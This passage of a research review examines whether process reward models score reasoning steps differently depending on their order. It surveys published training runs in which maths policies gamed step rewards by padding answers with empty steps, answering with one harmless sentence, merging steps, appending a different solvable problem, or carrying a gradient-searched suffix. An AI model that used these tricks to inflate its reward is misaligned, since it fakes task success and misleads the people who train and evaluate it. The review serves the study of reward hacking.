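Upward drift could explain some or all of the fall in correlation. If half the chains are corrupted and only those move, the overall rise of 0.021 means that corrupted chains gained 0.042 on average. That gain would account for the entire fall if the original scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13, but only about half of it if the standard deviation were 0.25, with noise or something else causing the rest. A mixture of drift and noise therefore fits the reported numbers more easily than noise alone,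 but we would need the spread of the original scores to work out the proportions.

The distinction matters most for training, since a policy could learn to exploit a consistent rise for wrong chains but not noise.

### Postponed errors as a possible cause

Moving correct steps ahead of a mistake, as in the earlier postponed-error example, would raise the scores of corrupted chains but not of correct ones, which have no mistake to postpone. In that example, moving a step ahead of the mistake raises its score from 0.2 to 0.9, which adds 0.07 to the mean of a ten-step chain. An average gain of 0.042 would therefore need only 0.6 such moves per corrupted chain.

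The reordering strategies were not designed to postpone mistakes, though, and in the simplest case two of them wouldn't. The highest-scoring step will usually come before the mistake. Moving it to the front doesn't change how many steps come before the mistake, and moving it to the back can put it after the mistake, which lowers the mean. Reversal moves some steps ahead of the mistake and others behind it. Because the mistake is near the middle and the steps after it mostly build on it, there is no obvious reason for more steps to move ahead than behind.

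The differences between PRMs don't clearly support the explanation either. Reordering hardly affected the correlation for Qwen's PRM, even though that PRM is good at locating the first error. One might expect its scores to drop there, so that postponing the error would help, but perhaps they recover afterwards.

The critic's small fall of 0.014 does fit this explanation, since the critic gives one verdict on the whole chain instead of averaging over steps. But a small fall would also fit almost any other explanation that depends on step scores.

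Shihab and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether scores rise because reordering postpones the mistake. They placed the mistakes themselves, so they can record each one's position before and after reordering. If postponement is the cause, the score should rise when the mistake moves later and fall when it moves earlier. If the scores of corrupted chains rise wherever the mistake moves, something else is responsible.

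Shihab and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that Math-Shepherd and the Skywork PRM mix the content of a step with its absolute position. Reordering alone can't confirm this, because it changes both a step's position and the text before it. Going by their titles, the two papers they cite in support are about forgetting in continual learning rather than reward models. One of their controls may count against the idea. Adding neutral filler text, which presumably also pushes later steps further down, reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012. They call that drop statistically insignificant. Its interval of ±0.005 excludes zero, but the drop is still small next to 0.152.

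Sensitivity to the preceding text is the more likely explanation, and standard PRM training does little to prevent it. Conventional PRMs learn to classify each step without modelling the dependencies between neighbouring prefixes, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). This training does not specifically encourage a PRM to give similar scores to two valid orders of the same steps.

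### Would another aggregation rule give the same result?

Shihab and colleagues average the step scores throughout, but not every developer uses these models that way. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the minimum step score for Math-Shepherd. The mean is a fairer choice for the Skywork PRM, because Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun, also averages the step rewards when it selects the best of 64 answers.

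Averaging the step scores could cause part of the effect. As the earlier example with one hard step showed, even a perfect estimator of success can separate right and wrong chains less well under the mean when the hard step comes late. In that case, the correlation does fall for anyone who uses the mean, but the drop isn't evidence that the PRM has misjudged the steps.

The two models with the largest falls, Math-Shepherd and the Skywork PRM, both estimate the probability of success. This suggests that the type of label may matter, but the other models also differ from them in training data and base model, so the test can't isolate label type as the cause.

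Using the minimum step score instead of the mean might remove much of Math-Shepherd's problem if postponed mistakes are the cause. It might also make the problem worse, because noise in one step's score can change the whole result, while the mean partly averages it out. Shihab and colleagues could find out without running the PRMs again, since they have already computed the step scores needed for both the minimum and the last-step score. Until someone makes this comparison, the fall of 0.152 applies to Math-Shepherd with averaging and may not apply to Math-Shepherd as its developers use it.

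### Which models were tested?

Shihab and colleagues list two checkpoints (specific model files) whose names don't match the developers' public releases. Their table lists an 8B Skywork PRM (about eight billion parameters), but Skywork's PRMs have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Skywork lists its 8B model as a text generator. The simplest explanation is a typo for the 7B PRM. If the text generator was loaded instead, the study's second-largest reordering effect didn't come from a PRM.

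The DeepSeek entry is "deepseek-math-7b-prm". DeepSeek's official collection of maths models contains base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-learning versions at that size, but no PRM by that name. Someone else may have published one, or Shihab and colleagues may have adapted another DeepSeek model. In their table, they describe both this model and the Skywork one as "PRM-style" verifiers and say that the code release supplies the adapter that extracts the models' scores.

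The RLHFlow entry in the table is ambiguous. RLHFlow has published two PRMs with the same Llama base model, one trained on Deepseek-PRM-Data and the other on Mistral-PRM-Data. The checkpoint name in the table omits the ending that distinguishes them, but the reference list points to the Deepseek-PRM-Data model.

RLHFlow's baseline correlation of 0.100 is suspicious for another reason. When Skywork used the Deepseek-data version to choose among 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH rose from 49.7% for a single answer to 56.1%. Both results can be right, because choosing among natural answers is a different task from detecting a planted mistake. But the low correlation might also come from how the experiment extracted the scores. The table doesn't specify whether it used a native reward head or a token-score adapter.

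The other two PRMs are clearly identified. The Math-Shepherd name appears in a vendor's listing, PromptLayer's *math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm*, and the Qwen name matches the developer's own page. One of these two PRMs shows a large reordering effect and the other a small one, and this contrast is the most secure part of the comparison. The claim that several PRMs are highly sensitive to order depends on the Skywork result.

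Shihab and colleagues describe a code release with the exact prompts, the score adapters and the plotting script. The adapters should show which checkpoints the experiment loaded. If the release also includes the stored scores, readers could use them to answer several of the questions above. There is no sign so far of peer review, an independent replication or a later version that corrects the names.

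### From altered chains to trained policies

The design includes a control that reorders steps at random, but the reported figures don't include its result, which makes the results of the three strategies harder to interpret. If random admissible orders caused the same fall in correlation, the PRMs would be sensitive to unfamiliar orders in general. A much smaller fall would suggest that the strategies' particular moves, such as shifting the best-scored step, were responsible. The neutral filler control can't replace this comparison because it adds text and keeps the original steps in order.

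All the chains are solutions to maths problems, where tracking variables is a workable way to find dependencies between steps. In code or legal analysis, dependencies may be harder to extract, so more of the reorderings could be invalid. It isn't clear whether the scores would rise or fall.

Shihab and colleagues also didn't train a policy or run best-of-N selection. They rewrote finished chains and measured how the scores changed, which shows that some PRMs respond to order but not that a model would learn to exploit it. A policy might rarely write chains like the reordered ones. The fall in correlation also doesn't measure how much reward a policy could gain, because subtracting 0.1 from every reordered score would leave the correlation unchanged. A policy would need an order that raises its reward on new problems, and the pooled results for the three strategies don't identify one.

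## Other tests of what reward models notice about order

A good scorer should keep its score the same when reordering leaves the reasoning valid and lower it when reordering breaks the reasoning. Shihab and colleagues report results only for valid reorderings. Three other studies of reward models are each relevant to one of these requirements, although none moves whole steps.

### Reordering inside a step

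PRM-BiasBench, a benchmark from *Reward Under Attack*, comes closest to a second reordering test. Tiwari and colleagues built it by altering solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which human annotators marked the errors. One of the eight alterations changes the order of the text within a step. In the published example, the original step starts with Josh's two apples, adds two more and concludes that he has four. The altered step gives the total first and then the reason. This isn't quite a pure reordering, because it also replaces "so" with "since".

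GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, wrote the edits and then checked them. For edits meant to be harmless, it had to confirm that only the wording had changed, not the calculations or the path to the conclusion. For harmful edits, it had to confirm that the intended flaw was there. Tiwari and colleagues then inspected the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5 and threw out those with other problems.

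The table gives the average change in the chain score, with the standard deviation in brackets. The Qwen chain score is the lowest step score, and the Skywork chain score is the score of the last step.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Adding words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Cutting words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
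| Unfounded assumption in a step | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| No question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Reordering within a step has almost no effect on the scores on average, while an unfounded assumption or different numbers lower them much more, especially for Qwen. Part of the difference between the PRMs probably comes from how the step scores are aggregated. In the example of an unfounded assumption, the first step of a remainder problem also assumes that a and b are both greater than 20. One bad step is enough to lower the minimum of the step scores. But if the calculation carries on as before, the answer stays right, and there is little reason for the last score to fall in a PRM that estimates the probability of success.

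The small effect of reordering is believable, but the manual check makes harmless edits look a little safer than they are. A reviewer could remove a pair if GPT-4o accidentally damaged a step and the score fell by 0.7, but nobody checked the pairs whose scores barely moved.

The paper's text and table also disagree in places. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises an unrelated question, with a typical fall of about 0.8, but the table gives an average fall of 0.20, which is smaller than Qwen's. According to a figure caption, Skywork's scores vary slightly more than Qwen's after harmless edits, but in the table they vary less after reordering. It would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the difference between 0.08 and 0.05.

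More importantly, the test may hardly measure whether reordering can raise a score. Qwen's scores fell by an average of 0.85 after the numbers changed, so those chains must have averaged at least 0.85 to begin with. If the reordered chains started equally high, few of them could have gained the 10% that Shihab and colleagues count as inflation. For Qwen, then, the test mainly measures whether good chains lose reward, but reward hacking depends on whether bad chains gain it.

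### Why the Skywork PRM looks stable in one study and not in the other

The Skywork PRM hardly reacted to reordering within a step, but it was one of the two models most sensitive to order when Shihab and colleagues moved whole steps. These results are compatible because the two studies changed and measured different things.

In either version, the PRM has read all of Josh's step when it scores that step, and every later step comes after the same facts. Moving a whole step, by contrast, changes which facts the PRM has read when it scores some of the other steps. Stability under reordering within a step is therefore a much weaker property than position invariance.

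The way a study combines step scores can also hide an effect of reordering. Suppose a three-step chain scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in its original order, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 after the first two steps are swapped. The last-step score is 0.9 both times, but the mean rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Tiwari and colleagues use the last-step score for the Skywork PRM, while Shihab and colleagues use the mean. Even if both studies had moved whole steps, the PRM could have looked stable in one and unstable in the other. When an admissible reordering leaves the final step in place, the PRM bases its last score on the same steps in a different order.

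The studies also use different measures. The average change in score can be near zero even when correlation falls, if correct chains lose score and wrong ones gain it. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap. For noise alone to cause the Skywork PRM's fall in correlation, the score shifts would have to be almost as spread out as the original scores. The shifts within steps have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the original scores probably varied more than that. If these shifts follow a bell curve, only about 5% of chains that start at 0.6 would gain more than a tenth, compared with the 30.2% that Shihab and colleagues found. Moving whole steps, averaging the scores, or both must have produced larger shifts.

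The models may also differ, since Tiwari and colleagues tested the 7B Skywork PRM and Shihab and colleagues list an 8B one. Applying both kinds of reordering to the same chains, and scoring each result by both the mean step score and the last step's score, would show how much each difference matters.

### Removing parts of the chain

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted parts of the input instead of moving them. They removed the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the boxed answer. They also paired the solution with a different question or put random numbers into the original question. They scored each chain by its last step and recorded the size of the score change but not its direction.

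With the 1.5B Skywork PRM, removing the question changed the scores least. Removing the last half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half, and leaving only the boxed answer changed them most. Xu and colleagues also ranked between 4 and 32 answers to each question before and after the changes. The ranking stayed closest to the original when only the question was removed, and changed considerably more when the first half of the steps was removed.

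They then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average accuracy on four maths benchmarks with eight candidates. The policy was a 7B Qwen maths model for the Skywork PRMs and a much weaker 1B Llama model for the RLHFlow PRM.

| What the PRM reads | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.0 | 65.8 | 31.1 |
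| No first half | 65.5 | 66.2 | 30.8 |
| No last half | 64.2 | 64.3 | 29.7 |
| Unrelated question | 65.2 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Xu and colleagues identify the unrelated question as the most damaging change. This is clearly true for RLHFlow, where selection became worse than no selection. For both Skywork PRMs in this table, removing the last half of the steps did slightly more damage than the unrelated question, but the differences are small and individual results are noisy. For example, with the last half removed, selection by the 1.5B PRM reached 84.0% on MATH500 with four candidates, 87.0% with eight and 83.6% with sixteen.

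The paper's argument rests on the contrast between removing the question and replacing it with a wrong one. Neither change would affect a PRM that never used the question. These PRMs perform well without the question but worse with one that conflicts with the solution, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the PRMs check whether the parts of the input fit together, not whether the solution follows from the problem. But solutions usually repeat the important facts of the question, so a PRM may be able to reconstruct most of the problem from the steps. In that case, removing the question removes little information, and good scores without it don't show a lack of understanding.

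If PRMs do mainly check consistency, they might penalize inadmissible orders too little. A chain that opens with "a + b = 10" and only later gives a and b their values contains no contradiction, and its only fault is the order of its statements. The experiments did not test this prediction, because they truncated chains and never reordered them. The phrase "disrupting the reasoning flow" in the paper's abstract does not refer to shuffled steps.

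Truncation is a poor substitute for reordering because it removes information, and a good scorer may well respond to that. When the last half is cut off, the last-step score comes from the middle of the solution, before some of the mistakes have happened, so even a perfect estimator of success would choose less well.

Removing the last half of the steps usually removes the answer as well. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns about this problem in studies that corrupt parts of a chain to find which positions matter. In its tests of language models, the apparent importance of the last position followed the answer text when the format changed. With a 7B model, corrupting the end had about seven times the effect of corrupting the middle. The paper recommends testing PRMs on chains with and without an explicit answer at the end. Xu and colleagues could separate the effect of losing the steps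 from the effect of losing the answer by removing the last half of the steps but keeping the boxed answer.

Removing the first half is more relevant to inadmissible orders, since it leaves steps that use results no earlier step establishes. The 7B Skywork PRM still selected candidates almost as well, at 66.2% compared with 66.7%. But every candidate lost its first half, so the PRM could have lowered all the scores and kept much the same ranking. Only the direction of the score changes would show whether it penalised the missing premises.

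### Missing premises, circular steps and late errors

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether PRMs notice gaps in an argument. The researchers had GPT-4o introduce particular kinds of faults into correct solutions from PRM800K, then checked a tenth of the results by hand. More than 92% of these were reasonable examples of the intended fault. The full benchmark has 6,216 problems in nine categories. None shuffles steps, but two are related to order.

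In the category for missing prerequisites, a chain lacks a premise or condition that it needs. A PRM that reads from left to right can't distinguish a late premise from a missing one until it reaches the premise. A PRM that overlooks missing premises will therefore probably overlook many inadmissible orders too. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark includes faults such as skipping a necessary case analysis, which may be harder to spot than using *a* before calculating it.

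The circular logic category is less relevant here than it sounds. Song and colleagues define circular logic as a chain that returns to an earlier step before going on, and they treat it as a form of redundancy. This is closer to step inflation than to stating a conclusion before its premises.

Each score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for faulty steps. F1 is a standard measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Random guessing gives about 50.

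| Evaluator | Missing prerequisites | Circular logic | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 81.6 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Skywork 7B | 60.9 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 57.6 | 55.1 | 65.5 |
| RLHFlow (Deepseek data) | 49.0 | 48.9 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.2 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Average of 14 PRMs | 54.4 | 52.9 | 57.7 |

On missing prerequisites, the average PRM scores only slightly better than chance and far below humans. This is the best available hint that PRMs do not reliably penalise a step that lacks support. Qwen also does distinctly worse on missing prerequisites and circular chains than it does overall. In the circular chains, it accepts 96.1% of the correct steps but flags only 16.3% of the faulty ones.

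The Skywork results are less certain because Song and colleagues give the 7B model 41.2 instead of 62.8 in their detailed results for circular logic, and do not explain the difference. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), which reports results for each fault category.

Song and colleagues also found that several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, are better at detecting errors that come later in the chain. General-purpose proprietary models showed no such trend. The trend in PRMs would work against the postponed-error effect, because a PRM would be more likely to detect a mistake that the policy had moved later. The policy would still collect high scores for the steps before the mistake, but it might now lose reward for a mistake that the PRM would have missed near the start.

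But the comparison doesn't move the same error to different positions, and different types of error tend to appear at different points in the chain. The first fault comes at step 4.9 on average in the circular chains, and at step 11.4 in those with overconfident false statements. PRMs average 52.9 on the circular chains and 64.2 on the overconfident ones. Later faults may therefore be easier to detect because of their type rather than their position. A late faulty step may also follow an earlier faulty step that has already lowered the PRM's scores.

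### Orders that break the reasoning

A direct test of whether PRMs penalise inadmissible orders would shuffle whole steps regardless of their dependencies and compare the scores. Shihab and colleagues list such a control but give no result for it. *CRoS* shuffles whole steps, but its reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, not a PRM.

PRMs are language models with extra training, so some evidence about language models in general is relevant. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) randomly shuffled the lines of reasoning chains and asked models to extract the answer. The models did almost as well as they did with the original order. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, two of the models got nothing right without the chain, so they were using its content rather than solving the problems themselves.

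Extracting an answer is a different task from judging the reasoning. But a PRM that estimates the probability of success may not give a scrambled chain a lower score if it can still extract the right answer from it.

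## What policies learn when trained on step rewards

We found no published training run that measures step order. Several researchers have trained policies on step scores and seen the reward rise while accuracy stalled or fell. In the failures they describe, the policy changed how many steps it wrote or what the steps contained, and they don't report whether the order changed too. The runs still show which weaknesses a policy exploits first. In two of the failures, the extra reward may also depend on where the policy put a piece of text.

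*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the earliest of these runs, which added step scores to a reward for correct answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning step scores into a training signal. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses a PRM that writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. *Reward Under Attack* adds two training runs to its tests of edited solutions.

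| Experiment | Policy | PRM | Algorithm | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | same base model, labels from sampled completions | PPO | yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two others | Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | RLOO | in some runs |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained to write verdicts | GRPO | no |
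| *Reward Under Attack* | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Skywork 1.5B or Qwen 7B | GRPO | no |

RLOO, like GRPO, samples several answers to each question. It subtracts the average reward of the other answers from the reward of each one.

### Writing more steps than the problem needs

Gao and colleagues started with a policy that solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training it on a reward for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When they added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and the policy wrote longer answers with many more steps.

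In one published chain, the task is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The chain opens with "Understand pattern", which scores 0.98, and continues with "Find known numbers", which scores 0.97. By the end, the steps are single words or an emoji, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward is 146.42. Each step scores at most 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, so the chain must have more than 140 steps.

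Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM can't recognise meaningless repetition as poor, but their example only half supports this, because 0.13 is a low score. Summing the scores means that any positive score increases the total, so 39 steps at 0.13 add up to slightly more reward than a correct answer. The opening steps are a clearer failure of judgement, or at least of labelling, because they also contain no mathematics but score above 0.9.

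The position of the padding didn't matter. In a separate test on finished solutions, Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps to the end of a correct solution, and the total reward rose far above the original's. Repeating a step in the middle had the same effect. This is step inflation, which doesn't depend on the order of the useful steps.

Rahman and colleagues found a milder form under a different reward, which gave 60% of the weight to the PRM's final verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct. On one problem about number bases, the policy wrote 19 steps early in training and 39 later, reaching the right answer both times. The later version uses separate steps for remarks such as what the notation means. If one step in each version were wrong, the extra steps would raise the reward only from 0.979 to 0.990. But GRPO's scaling can turn even this small gain into a strong signal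 when the sampled answers otherwise score alike.

Postponing a mistake might not increase this reward. Rahman and colleagues gave the model that labelled their training data a worked example in which a compound-interest solution has a calculation error at step 4. Steps 5 and 6 are also marked wrong because they use the wrong value. An admissible reordering can't move those steps ahead of the error, and a later step that didn't use the value should count as correct wherever it stands. A PRM that had learned this convention perfectly would therefore not reward postponing the error, whereas a PRM whose scores stay low after any mistake would. Nobody has checked which of the two this PRM resembles.

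A reward for correct answers doesn't always stop the padding. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems. At training step 361, very long and repetitive answers began to pass the answer checker, and accuracy collapsed four steps later. They tried giving such answers no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition measure didn't catch.

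In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked for the same incentive without training a policy. They took about 84,000 labelled chains for 5,750 questions from the VersaPRM data. For each chain, they added up the step labels (1 for a good step, −1 for a bad one) and a reward for a correct answer. They found that 3.2% of the chains had a wrong answer but the highest total for their question. Because there are almost 15 chains per question, a wrong chain may have had the highest total on as many as 47% of the questions, or fewer if several wrong chains tied. They also report that 44.8% of chains were correct but didn't have the highest total, but this figure is less informative because it includes correct chains that lost to other correct chains.

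The count doesn't separate length from order, but order could matter in these data. If the released labels stop at the first mistake, like those Zeng and colleagues used for training, a wrong chain earns a point for each good step before its mistake and loses one for the mistake, and the steps after it don't count. Moving good, independent steps ahead of the mistake would then raise the total.

### Stopping before the solution

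A sum can also reward a policy for writing less, if bad steps get negative scores. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained does this. They give an example with nine steps, of which the first three think about the problem and the other six try to solve it. The training signal for each step is the sum of its own score and all later ones:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
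| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Signal | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

The whole response scores 2.54, but it would have scored 2.71 if it had stopped after step 3. Training on this example makes the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, including step 4, which itself has a good score.

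When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, even with a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. One response from a policy that failed in this way lists seven steps, in a sensible order, for simplifying a trigonometric expression. The last step is to add up the results and obtain the final value, but the response never calculates anything.

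The signal for a step depends on the order of the chain. If step 4 could move to the end and keep its score, its signal would rise from −0.17 to 0.90, but the chain's total would still be 2.54. Averaged over many samples, and without discounting, this kind of training favours whatever raises the total. Moving the step doesn't raise the total, so its effect on individual steps is mostly noise and doesn't in itself train the policy to reorder steps.

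Training on the lowest step score instead of the sum delayed the failure. The policy stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and its best saved version averaged 49.3%. Around step 270, the reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. Runs without any reward for correct answers eventually produced responses such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or no text at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow.

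When a response's reward is the minimum of its step rewards, every further step can lower it, so the safest response is a single harmless sentence. The Qwen run in *Reward Under Attack* arrived at such a response much sooner. Its reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

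The difference in speed may come from the problems. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small general model on AIME 2024 problems, almost none of which it could solve, while Cheng and colleagues used a stronger maths model on easier problems. A policy has more to gain from an empty answer when its real attempts almost always contain a mistake. However, the PRMs and training settings also differed, so this explanation is only plausible.

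None of these collapses can involve reordering in their final form, because a response with one step has only one order. A policy might rearrange steps before it collapses, but the published reward and accuracy curves wouldn't show it.

### Packing the solution into one step

A policy can also reduce the number of steps without leaving anything out. Cheng and colleagues treat a blank line as the boundary between steps. In one version of their method, the policy learned to stop writing blank lines, so the PRM scored the whole solution as a single step. In their example, the policy writes well over a dozen lines to find the length of a triangle's median and gets √545 instead of the correct answer, 30.

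Rahman and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a reward that gives each correct step 1/K in a solution of K steps, and each wrong step −1/K. They suggest that the policy avoids dividing its reward among many steps. But the division alone doesn't favour short solutions, because the rewards in a fully correct solution add up to 1 however many steps it has. The preference comes from what happens next. The method subtracts the average step reward, μ, from every step and divides by the standard deviation, σ, which makes the total

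(1 − Kμ) / σ

If μ is 0.1, a correct solution in ten steps gets a total of zero, and a correct solution in one step gets 0.9/σ. Each extra step lowers the total by μ/σ. Cheng and colleagues traced their own case to a similar subtraction and replaced it with one that didn't depend on the number of steps.

This failure doesn't change the order of the reasoning, or necessarily its wording, but it matters for detecting reordering. If a check relies on the step boundaries that the policy writes, the policy can put several calculations in one step and reorder them undetected. To catch this, the check would have to divide the text into steps independently.

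### First steps and last steps

Two failures come closer to order manipulation because their extra reward may depend on where a step is placed. In the first, the policy opens with a step that contributes nothing, such as a restatement of the question. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains why a PRM might reward this. If a step's score is the probability that a capable model will finish the solution correctly, the restatement gets a high score because the model can solve the problem just as well after it as before. Setlur and colleagues therefore prefer to score the change in that probability, which would be zero here.

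The opening steps in the chain from Gao and colleagues probably got their scores for this reason. That PRM was trained on hard labels, which marked a step correct if at least one of eight completions by a larger model was correct. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. "Understand pattern" doesn't hinder those attempts, so it would usually be labeled correct.

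Placement could then matter a lot, because a mistake lowers the scores of the steps after it. A restatement might score 0.9 at the top of the chain and 0.1 below a mistake, unless it prompts the model completing the solution to start again. A policy that adds one empty sentence can therefore get more reward by putting it early. But most of the reward comes from adding the sentence at all, and summing the step scores would reward the addition even in the worst position.

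In the second failure, the policy adds the extra text at the end. Rahman and colleagues first trained their policy on the PRM's final verdict alone, with no rules on answer format. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem, fail, and then append a different problem that it could solve.

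In their example, a woman walks to a coffee shop, and the question asks how many minutes the walk takes at a certain speed. The policy correctly works out that her original speed is 2.5 kilometres per hour but gives that as the answer, when the correct answer is 204 minutes. It then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −½, and does so again. The response received the full reward. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the reward model judged the appended matrix problem instead of the question asked.

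Step scores did not directly contribute to this because only the verdict on the whole response counted. An outcome model trained on the same data failed in the same way, although it took about 400 steps. Rahman and colleagues stopped the behaviour by allowing only one answer and no text after it.

Nobody tested whether the matrix had to come last. The two halves of the response don't use each other's results, so swapping them is an admissible reordering, and the response fails to answer the question in either order. If the reward stayed at 1.0 with the matrix first, including any solved problem would be enough to earn it. If the reward dropped, the policy would have learned something about placement as well as content. The test would require only the saved responses and the reward model.

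There is some evidence that adding the right ending can give a flawed solution a high score. In a separate experiment in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues used the PRM's gradients to search for a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the score of a flawed solution when added to the end. Adding the string to eight solutions that weren't part of the search raised the average score given by the 1.5B Skywork PRM from 0.305 to 0.924. Strings of this kind were mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore".

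The larger Skywork PRM was much harder to fool, and its score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377. For the Qwen PRM, Tiwari and colleagues had to put the string before the solution, because text after the first mistake couldn't raise the lowest step score. The Qwen PRM's score fell slightly. The best place for added text therefore depends on the aggregation rule, but they tried only one position for each PRM, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the position affected the scores.

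### Could order explain part of a reward gain?

The Skywork run in *Reward Under Attack* is the best candidate for a hidden order effect, because the policy kept writing what looked like full solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 3–4%, about one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Tiwari and colleagues describe the outputs as elaborate but flawed.

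They then tried to find out how much of the gain was due to style. They took the trained policy's answers to new problems from AIME 2025, had the text rephrased without changing the mathematics, and scored it again:

| Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

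The split is useful but rough. They don't report rephrasing the untrained policy's answers, so some of the drop could come from rephrasing itself. In their earlier test, rephrasing lowered the scores of the 7B Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, but this run used the 1.5B version. More importantly, "content" means everything that rephrasing leaves unchanged. They define rephrasing as changing word choice and syntax, so the steps presumably stayed in the same order. If the policy had learned an order that scored higher, the 0.226 would include that gain, along with any real improvement and any padding.

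An order effect in this run would have to be fairly subtle, because the reward was the last step's score and the concluding step usually has to stay at the end.

The absence of reported reordering in the other runs is weak evidence that policies don't learn it, because simpler failures earned far more reward. Reordering adds little when a policy can collect a reward of 146 by adding steps, and it can't improve on the 1.0 that another policy gets for one sentence. The runs with summed scores also collapsed so early that a subtler habit had little time to develop. Reordering may become more visible once developers have blocked padding and empty answers, since it passes any check on length, repetition or format. This is a guess that researchers could test.

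### How to measure the effect of order

The rephrasing test suggests the method. Instead of changing the words and keeping the order, an experimenter would change the order and keep the words:

1. Give the same new questions to the policy before and after training.
2. Split each answer into steps by a fixed rule, and work out which steps depend on which.
3. Draw several other admissible orders for each answer.
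4. Score the original and the reordered versions with the PRM and the aggregation rule used in training.

For each answer c, the advantage of the order in which the policy wrote it is

A(c) = S(c) − average S over the other admissible orders

where S is the chain score. The effect of training is the average of A for the trained policy minus the average of A for the untrained one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the untrained policy's answers score 0.30 as written and 0.28 with their steps reordered, while the trained policy's answers score 0.64 and 0.56. The advantage of the written order has grown from 0.02 to 0.08, so order would account for 0.06 of the total gain of 0.34, or about 18%.

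The comparison with the untrained policy is essential because PRMs learn from solutions in ordinary orders and may prefer them, so even an untrained policy's answers could lose reward when their steps are rearranged. Rearranged answers can also lose reward because words such as "first" and "next" end up in the wrong place. If training makes the policy use more of these words, A will rise even though the policy hasn't learned a better order. The experimenter should therefore remove them from all the answers before scoring.

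The trained policy may also write chains with more independent steps, which can be arranged in more orders. The comparison has to leave out answers with only one admissible order, and it would be best to group the rest by similar numbers of orders. Padding needs its own tests. Rescoring an answer after deleting an empty opening sentence shows how much that sentence changes the score, and rescoring it after moving the sentence shows the effect of position. For the appended matrix problem, the same two tests would separate the effect of including the extra solution from the effect of putting it last.

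A positive result wouldn't prove reward hacking, because the policy might have learned a clearer order that any good reader would prefer, or one that helps it avoid mistakes while it writes. Rearranging a finished answer can't reveal the second benefit, since it doesn't change which mistakes the answer contains. The experimenter should therefore check accuracy, score the answers with a second PRM, and analyse right and wrong answers separately. If the policy has learned to postpone errors, A should grow mostly in wrong answers, and the first mistake should come later than in a typical admissible order of the same steps.

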